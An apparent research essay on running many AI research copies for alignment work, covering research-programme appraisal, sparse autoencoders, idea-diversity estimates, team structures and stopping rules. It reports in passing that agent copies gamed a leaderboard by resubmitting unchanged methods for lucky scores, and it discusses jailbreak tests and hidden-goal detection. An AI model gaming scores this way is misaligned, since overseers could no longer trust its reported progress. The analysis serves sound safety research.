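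People had also chosen all the mathematical problems, most of them decades ago. Du and Chung's agents had more freedom in a study of *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The agents matched two findings that human researchers had reached at about the same time. They also found what Du and Chung believe is a new way to restore the transfer where it had failed. The results were weaker when the agents chose their own questions about planning in the game-playing AI. An author of the original paper rated 24 proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

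## Recognising a failed programme when results are hard to check

Whether copies notice that an approach has stalled depends on what they can measure. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak runs, copies changed method after seeing a better one on a leaderboard. When research is hard to check, no available test or expert can reliably establish its correctness or value, so copies get no such signal.

Without a reliable test of success, ten years of results can leave us almost as unsure whether a research programme is sound as we were at the start. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be sound or fruitless. A sound one has a 20% chance of a real success each year, and a fruitless one has none. After ten years without a success, the chance that the programme is sound has fallen to about 10%. Now suppose that nobody can tell real successes from convincing false ones, and that a fruitless programme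 seems to succeed in 15% of years, compared with 20% for a sound one. After ten years with two apparent successes, the chance that the programme is sound is 52%, up from 50% at the start.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to explain when scientists are right to stick with a theory that seems to have failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of further assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

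In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. If no telescope finds one, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and if a satellite finds no dust, that the satellite's instruments may be at fault. Lakatos thought this stubbornness was reasonable as long as each change predicted something new and some of the predictions came true. He called such a programme *progressive*. A *degenerating* programme predicts nothing new, or its new predictions keep failing and its members explain the failures away.

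Suppose a team of copies believes that a certain internal signal reveals when a model is lying, but their detector misses some lies. They might explain the misses by saying that the signal moves elsewhere in long conversations. The programme is progressing if they can use this explanation to predict where the signal will be in a model they haven't examined, and they then find it there. If the explanation only accounts for the misses they already know about, the programme is degenerating.

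Conceptual work often makes no predictions, but Lakatos had a version of the test for that too. He applied it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Each difficulty produced smaller problems, and Carnap ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The programme looked busy because it kept solving problems, but Lakatos thought a programme was degenerating when it solved only problems of its own making. He saw nothing wrong with changing the problem if the new one was more important. Copies could drift this way very quickly, since inventing and solving small problems takes them almost no effort. To notice the drift, someone has to compare the current problem with the original one and judge which matters more.

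### Degenerating programmes can recover

In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not whole numbers. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them, and some gave up. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that what chemists treated as one pure element could be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which no chemical reaction would separate. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a good reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

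Prout's followers all assumed that chemistry could separate any two elements, and physicists working on something else corrected the mistake. A thousand copies of one researcher, all with the same hidden assumption, would be worse off than the chemists if nobody else was working on related problems.

Lakatos's test has also led to a conclusion that later looked wrong. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

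The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that such recoveries create a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, the test gives them no guidance. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and asked only that members of a degenerating programme admit its failures.

A lab has to decide where its computing power goes, so appraising programmes is not enough. But it can cut a programme back without closing it. In the earlier example based on Kitcher's model, the best division of ten workers still put two on a programme with only a 10% chance of being right.

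### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

One alignment team recently made such a cut. A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for a concept a person could recognise. They scored autoencoders by how accurately a given number of features reproduced the original numbers.

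Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this research. New designs improved the score, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for making models understandable, and the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could achieve that.

In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belonged to this team, reported a different kind of test. If the features matched the model's own concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should work well on unfamiliar inputs. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, then tested them on requests disguised with new jailbreaks. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses all the original numbers, was nearly perfect. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One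 using about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In Lakatos's terms, the programme had made a new prediction that failed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods matched autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to win, recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they built stronger methods to compare against. The two studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, but Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other projects.

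The team made autoencoder research a lower priority but said it might return to this work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where researchers can test whether their methods help.

This doesn't show that the programme has failed. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders good at revealing things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by performance on tasks rewards beating simple methods rather than producing understanding. The objection has some force against the harmful-request test, since a poor classifier might still help people understand a model. But a test can measure understanding directly.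 In one that Google DeepMind recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

Sparse autoencoder research had a score that was improving, so a team of copies told to improve it would have had good reason to continue. The human researchers changed course only after they asked what autoencoders could do that methods that needed fewer resources could not. Copies could ask the same question, but ranking them by reconstruction error would give them no incentive to do so.

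### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In *number-go-up* work, success means improving a clear measurement, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. In *normal science*, people ask whether an experiment was sound, how well an explanation fits other data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this second category because people are good at checking proofs. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have few ways to evaluate the work beyond thinking and arguing about it.

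Carlsmith classifies research by whether it can be tested, not by how difficult its ideas are. He counts relativity as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it. Much alignment research is also normal science. For example, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Conceptual alignment research includes attempts to define agency, and arguments about dangers that researchers can't demonstrate in any existing model. Some of these questions become testable as models improve, as has happened with theories about deceptive models.

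Carlsmith proposes automating checkable work first, and the argument for this is that automated experiments could improve how people evaluate the rest. A lab could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. It could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. It could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones whose answers people can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems too hard to check.

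Catching planted mistakes is weak evidence that a method will catch natural ones. People can often confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, but they can't confirm that an argument has no others. A method that catches 95% of planted mistakes might still miss an assumption nobody thought to question, like the one Prout's followers made about chemistry.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. But he says that deciding whether such an AI is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one judgement.

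### Why later work may not correct an error

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is mainly about that judgement. In it, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next is safe. They argue that even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

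Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it reliably even though nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks include deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model, which research directions deserve more resources, and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Recognising a fruitless programme is therefore one of the tasks on which they expect both people and AI to make undetected mistakes.

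Science usually survives such mistakes because later work exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test may be the model's release. If researchers wrongly judge the model safe, they might not discover the mistake until it has done serious harm.

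Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. If agents begin to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

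Agreement between studies is much weaker evidence when the studies share an assumption. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each study always finds a safe model safe but has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous one safe. If ten independent studies all find the model safe, the chance that it is dangerous is about 1 in 170,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them find any model safe, the chance of danger is about 1 in 21. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would leave it at about that level.

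Copies share weights and training, and even different models often make the same mistakes, so the second calculation is more realistic for a team of copies. But people share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without measuring how much worse copies would be. They note that existing methods for helping people supervise AI, such as having two AIs debate a question, include no good way to combine evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

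Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on a good deal, and they differ mainly in how much they expect from experiments. Carlsmith treats experimental alignment research as roughly as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even a clean experiment measures a stand-in for alignment, and that how good the stand-in is remains a matter of opinion. The history of sparse autoencoders gives some support to both, because experiments did reveal the problem, but only after researchers had spent many months improving the wrong metric.

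### Does alignment research already favour easy problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, believes human researchers have mostly failed at this kind of judgement. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark where he lost them. He says most of the field works on easy problems instead of problems likely to decide whether humanity survives.

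Wentworth's explanation is mainly selection. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another field. Bob works on an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Suppose 50 people start on each problem, and each year 90% of those on the easy one continue, compared with 40% of those on the hard one. After three years, 92% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem, even though nobody decided that it was more important.

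Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which is that newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, turn to something easier, and only then find a reason for doing so. One of the excuses he lists is that work on today's AI will produce systems that can solve the harder problems. Carlsmith's plan is close to this, so the two disagree about whether it is a strategy or a rationalisation.

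Wentworth acknowledges that the selection model works the same way whether or not the easy problems are the right ones, so it can't show whether they are. He assumes that most researchers choose easy problems over the right ones, and leaves the detailed arguments to other essays. Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes the case for tractable problems. It believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers without feedback easily fool themselves. Where today's models allow only very poor tests, the team usually prefers to wait for better models. On this view, Alice's departure would be sensible, since her problem may become tractable later.

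Waiting for a question to become testable doesn't help if a lab needs the answer before it builds the model that would make the test possible. Someone then has to work on the question without being able to test their answers. Wentworth believes that alignment contains such questions, as do Bowkis and colleagues, whereas Carlsmith expects fewer of them to block a capable AI researcher.

### Would copies inherit the bias?

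If Wentworth is right, models learn what alignment research looks like from a literature written mostly by people like Bob. The copies in Chen and colleagues' study did tend to adopt whichever method dominated the literature on each failure. But the literature also includes Wentworth's complaint and a good deal of work on the problems he considers central. A model can probably explain the streetlight effect well and still choose the easier project.

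Training on tasks with automatic scores could produce the same preference even if the literature were balanced, because it rewards a model for finishing tasks. Du and Chung's agents also showed a streetlight effect, though those agents weren't working on alignment's hardest questions. No one has separated the influence of the literature from that of later training.

Copies should be easier than people to protect from selection. A copy doesn't need a grant, so a lab can keep it on Alice's problem indefinitely, provided the lab doesn't move computing power to whichever copies produce the most papers. A tendency to avoid hard problems would be harder to remove, because every copy would have it, whereas a human field can recruit people who don't. Wentworth believes that some people, especially physicists, can see how to start on problems where others have no idea what to do.

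Wentworth estimates that the hardest alignment problems require roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a PhD. Given the mathematical results of 2026, the best models seem unlikely to fail for lack of technical skill.

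## Designing a pipeline that does not get stuck

A lab running many AARs decides what the copies read, which of them work together and when a project ends. These choices can reduce exhaustion, duplication or entrenchment, but reducing one can make another worse. For instance, a complete record of past attempts prevents duplication but also draws every copy towards the method with the best recorded results.

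### Measuring how often ideas are new

A lab can check whether the copies are running out of ideas before it does any experiments. It can ask them for many proposals, group those that contain the same idea, and count the ideas that appear only once. Dividing that count by the number of proposals gives the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next proposal will contain a new idea. If 40 of 1,000 proposals contain an idea that appears only once, that chance is about 4%.

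To see why this works, suppose idea *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of appearing in any one proposal. After *n* proposals, the chance that the next one is new is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all ideas. The expected number of singletons, or ideas proposed exactly once, is the sum of *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Dividing this by *n* gives almost the same sum as the first, regardless of how many ideas there are or how unequal their probabilities are.

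In the earlier example of a model with 100 favourite ideas and 900 rare ones, 1,000 proposals would contain about 90 singletons. This correctly puts the chance that the next proposal is new at about 9%, even though about 805 of the 1,000 ideas have not yet appeared. A low estimate therefore means that this model, with these instructions, mostly repeats itself. If the estimate rises when the lab gives the copies new directions or different reading, the copies were duplicating one another's work. If it stays low whatever the lab tries, they are more likely to have run out of ideas.

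A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of ideas by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₁ ideas have appeared once and *f*₂ twice. In the example, the estimate is only about 135 after the first 100 proposals but about 930 after 1,000, which is close to the true total, so the lab needs a large sample for an accurate estimate.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that proposals are independent, so the sample has to come from copies that can't see one another's ideas. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound which implies that an estimate from 1,000 independent proposals has at least a 95% chance of being within 16 percentage points of the truth, and one from 10,000 within 5 points. The usual error is much smaller. Rewording is a bigger problem in practice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that paraphrases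 inflate the apparent novelty when the software fails to group them. If 100 reworded repeats were counted as singletons along with the 40 real ones, the estimate would rise from 4% to 14%.

### Counting value separately

New ideas can be worthless, and a team can make progress with hardly any of them. Chen and colleagues' sycophancy team, for example, kept raising its scores while almost always using the same technique. A lab that monitored only novelty would have stopped that team, and rewarding novelty would have led to many odd proposals.

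*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) adapts the estimate by counting only the interesting singletons. Suppose two models each make 1,000 proposals. The first produces 300 singletons, of which 5 work in lab tests, and the second produces 40 singletons, of which 20 work. The chance that the next proposal is both new and valuable is about 0.5% for the first model and 2% for the second, so the more repetitive model is four times as useful. The method makes this estimate for each source of ideas, and the estimates determine which source to query next. In an AAR team, a source could be a model, a set of instructions or a reading list.

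Most of the effort goes into testing, since the lab has to try the singletons to find out which ones work. When research is hard to check, someone has to judge the singletons' value instead, and the estimate is only as good as that judgement. If the programme produces many new ideas but few valuable ones, it may be fruitless, or the test may be unable to detect a success.

### Several small teams

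Copies that share results avoid repeating one another's work, but they also imitate one another. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which the members of each small team share a forum but never hear from other teams. They gave copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent had 12 hours.

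The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 solitary agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

A short calculation explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts scores

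μ + σ*a*_*N*

on average, where *a*_*N* is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, a solitary agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with 8.5. The formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams, an advantage of 13%. The measured advantage was 17%. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck.

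Large teams also converged. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes, and going from 64 agents to 100 lowered the score on all four tasks. The evidence on large teams is limited, with only one to five runs per size. Their forum also listed only the newest and unread posts, so better software might help.

Teams did worse on a groundwater problem when one agent managed the others. The best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, less than the 76.5 that an average unmanaged team scored. The workers had to wait for the manager to assign all the work and could share findings only through it. A coordinator that divides the work once, at the start, would avoid this. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a way to do so with a single request. The model lists broad directions and the software splits the budget evenly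 among them, though the list can't include directions that the model never thinks of.

Small teams depend on a score to pick the winner, and research proposals have none. The best evidence on proposals comes from *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 10,000 of them from groups of agents on 20 topics. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of different ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups started with more varied ideas when members wrote alone before any discussion, and splitting into subgroups preserved more disagreement later. Groups of junior personas without a leader had an effective 8.1 ideas, compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields, although a language model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher (8.5 against 7.9 out of 10). Having agents write alone first takes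 almost no extra effort, so it seems worth adopting even on this evidence.

### Islands that exchange results rarely

Teams that never communicate can't build on one another's discoveries. *Island methods*, which programmers borrowed from genetic algorithms, allow a little exchange. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which keeps several separate collections of programs, called islands. FunSearch shows a language model two good programs from one island, asks for a better one, scores the result and adds it to the same island. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a larger solution than any previously known for a problem about sets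 of points in eight dimensions.

Google DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve also uses islands, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the company has published few details. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has its own long-running agent, which periodically sees the best programs of neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. For AARs, an island could be a team with its own notes and leaderboard. Islands address entrenchment, because a method that dominates one island can't immediately take over the rest. However, islands may duplicate work by repeating one another's failures.

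*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) tested islands of programs that construct new variables from data. Merging all the islands into one pool hurt results the most. Exchanging programs when an island had stopped improving worked better than exchanging them at fixed intervals, which interrupted islands that were still making progress.

The largest controlled comparison is much less favourable. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, one component at a time. They compared every version, at equal budgets, with a baseline that always tries to improve the best program so far. They tested four models on three mathematical problems, which gave 12 model-problem pairs. The complete version, with islands, beat the baseline on a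 majority of the pairs in only 3% of resampled comparisons. A simple version that started 20% of its attempts from a random earlier program did so in 91%, although this advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tested.

This is evidence against using islands by default, but it isn't decisive. The complete version differed from the baseline in several other ways, and no run had more than 1,600 attempts, so each island had little time to develop. A lab with a short project should probably use separate teams and keep the best, and use islands only for searches long enough for the exchanges to help.

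### Do mixed-model teams earn their cost?

A team of different models might duplicate less work and find ideas that one model would be unlikely to reach. *DAK-UCB* (2026) found that three small open models each wrote repetitive sentences but repeated different things, so a mixture was more varied than any one of them. But more varied sentences don't guarantee better research, and a fair test would compare the mixed team with a single-model team that costs the same.

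Few experiments make that comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran debates between agents in which each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. *PACE* (2026) re-examined the results and found that the mixed teams always beat the average of the two single-model teams. They beat the better of the two in three debate formats and lost to it in a fourth, but the experiments did not match costs. Matching them can matter a great deal, since in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with specialised roles only tied with one agent even when it had two to three times as much computing.

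*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of teams of agents that had to rebuild programs they could run but not read. A team of 17 that mixed strong and cheap models scored within 1.4 points of a team of five strong models and cost 70% less. Cheap models helped when they explored the program's behaviour for a strong leader, but did harm when they wrote the code. All the models came from one family, so the gain came from price and division of labour rather than from different ways of thinking.

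The benefit of combining different models seems to depend on how they were trained. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined models' forecasts. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro added at most about 0.6 points to the better model's score, while adding an open model trained specially for forecasting gained about 2.7. A lab might therefore get more from further training one model on unusual material than from buying a second leading model. None of these studies compares a mixed team with an equally expensive single-model team on alignment research. Until one does, a lab could reasonably try running a small group on a second model, then enlarge the group if it produces valuable ideas that the main model doesn't.

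### Fresh agents and protected programmes

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' early product ideas constrain their later ones, as happens with people. A lab can counter this by regularly starting agents that haven't read the team's notes, survey or leaderboard. Clearing the conversation history is not always enough if the old files remain, as Cai and colleagues' restarts showed.

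Fresh agents risk rediscovering known failures. To limit this, the lab can let them write their proposals first and have another agent check these against the record before any experiment starts. A match shouldn't always rule out the experiment, because the earlier attempt may have failed through a bug. In the earlier example of a failed first test, a second, independent failure lowers the chance that the idea is right only from 24% to 19%. A promising failure is therefore worth repeating once, provided the new agent writes its own code so that it doesn't copy the bug.

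A fresh agent with a good unpopular idea also needs computing power to pursue it. In biomedicine, outsiders often moved into a subfield only after its star scientist had died. A lab can give outside ideas a chance earlier by reserving computing power that can't be reassigned based on leaderboard results. The leading approach loses little if it already has plenty of attempts. By Wang and colleagues' formula, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 80 lowers the expected best score by about 0.08 standard deviations, or one point on the network task. The loss is much greater if the leading programme needs one very large experiment, because the reserve could make that experiment impossible.

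### Review dates and stopping rules

Protected programmes need an end date, or the reserve itself becomes entrenched. Before a programme starts, the lab can write down when it will review the work and what result would justify continuing. Chen and colleagues do something similar with single experiments. Each copy describes its method before training, and the software freezes the description so the copy can't rationalise the result afterwards.

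Gupta and colleagues' data show that a review halfway through a run is more informative than one after 10%. They compared the ranking of runs partway through with the final ranking, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After 10% of a run, the correlation was between 0 and 0.47, depending on the model and problem. At the halfway point, it exceeded 0.7 in 11 of 12 cases.

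They then tried stopping runs in stages. Twelve runs started, five continued past the first quarter, two past the middle and one past the third quarter. This uses as much compute as five complete runs, since (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5. The average score was 85.8, compared with 84.5 for five runs that all finished. Stopping too many runs at once could lower the score, though. On one geometry problem, a small model scored 45.5 when 17 runs were cut to one at the first quarter, compared with 51.1 when five runs all finished.

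An approach can also look bad just because it has had few attempts. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found a task on which the search strategy that looked worst with one starting point was best with forty. A review should therefore compare approaches that have had similar numbers of independent starts.

When successes are rare, even a patient stopping rule will end many good research programmes. If a sound programme has a 5% chance of a visible success each week, 54% of sound programmes will have nothing to show after 12 weeks, and 29% after 24. A safer rule is to scale back a programme at its review date and close it only after a later review. When no score exists, the rule can follow Lakatos and specify predictions that the programme should have confirmed by then.

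Agents may also learn to satisfy the rule without making progress. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of these the copy had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Such a score could make a stalled programme appear to be improving, so an improvement should count only if it holds up in a repeat test.

### Replacing the model on a schedule

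If the copies get stuck because they share the same taste, fresh agents running the same model won't help, but a new model might. The closest experiments changed the search method rather than the model. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposed neural network designs until its proposals stopped improving, and then a conventional search program took over. On several tasks, this beat using the same total budget for more proposals from the model. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language-model agent levelled off while improving a small model's training, but a system that also learned to predict which candidates would score well got further.

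Spending a fixed budget on a team of small models sometimes works better than spending it on a stronger model. At equal cost, Wang and colleagues' small-model teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. The stronger model scored well but varied little from run to run, so buying more runs added little.

A replacement model may work badly with instructions written for the old one, and it may favor the same kinds of ideas. A lab can test for the second problem while both models are in use by asking the new one for proposals before it sees the archive, then counting the valuable ones that aren't already there. If there are almost none, the replacement has added competence but little variety.

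### Where human judgement still adds something

Starting from human-written ideas didn't raise the copies' scores, so people can probably contribute more by choosing and describing the problems. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the copies had no score to improve for failures that nobody had measured. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months learning how to describe their problems, because the natural wording often didn't lead the system to good solutions.

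People also have to decide whether two proposals are really the same idea, whether a new result matters, and whether a programme has drifted from its original question. An agent can help with each decision, but it may share the workers' blind spots if it runs on the same model. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an AAR's model use cost about $4 an hour, so one human hour costs as much as about 37 AAR-hours. At that price, human time is better spent on decisions that redirect 50 agents for a month than on writing code.

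### An illustrative allocation of 100 agents

The following example, in which all probabilities are invented, shows how these choices fit together. A lab has 100 agents for 12 weeks and wants to find out whether a model is hiding a goal. It lists four programmes and assumes for now that exactly one is right. If *n* agents work on the right one, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/20).

| Work | Chance of being right | Agents | Organisation |
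|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on the model's internal activity | 40% | 30 | Six teams of five |
| Audits in invented conversations | 30% | 25 | Five teams of five |
| Training the model to report its goals | 20% | 20 | Four teams of five |
| Conceptual work on what counts as a goal | 10% | 5 | One team whose members write alone before discussion |
| Approaches not on the list | Unknown | 10 | Two teams of fresh copies without the notes |
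| Approaches not on the list | Unknown | 10 | Two teams on another company's model |

The numbers for the listed programmes come from extending Kitcher's rule to four options and rounding to whole teams. The 80 agents have a 67% chance of success. Putting all 100 agents on the favourite would give a 40% chance, and dividing all 100 among the four programmes would give 75%.

Keeping 20 agents in reserve thus lowers the chance of success by about seven percentage points if the list is complete. If there is a 20% chance that the right programme is missing from the list, the reserve is worthwhile only if those agents would then have at least a 29% chance of finding the programme and succeeding. If there is a 40% chance that it is missing, they need only an 11% chance. The size of the reserve should therefore depend on how much the lab trusts its list.

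Teams share everything internally but exchange their best results with other teams in the same programme only when progress stalls. At week three, the lab restarts the weakest teams but closes no programme. At week six, two people spend a day reading a sample of the work and comparing it with predictions the teams wrote at the start. If they lower the favourite's chance from 40% to 20% and raise the others in proportion, the same rule assigns 15, 30, 25 and 10 agents, so the former favourite keeps half its agents. The last review is at week nine.

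At the $22 per AAR-hour that Wen and colleagues reported, the agents would cost about $4.4 million. Two people reviewing for three days at $150 an hour each would cost about $7,200.

When programmes are harder, it is again better to concentrate agents on fewer of them. If each programme were five times as hard, so that *n* agents succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/100), the rule would put about 54 of the 80 agents on the favourite, 26 on the audits and none on the other two programmes.
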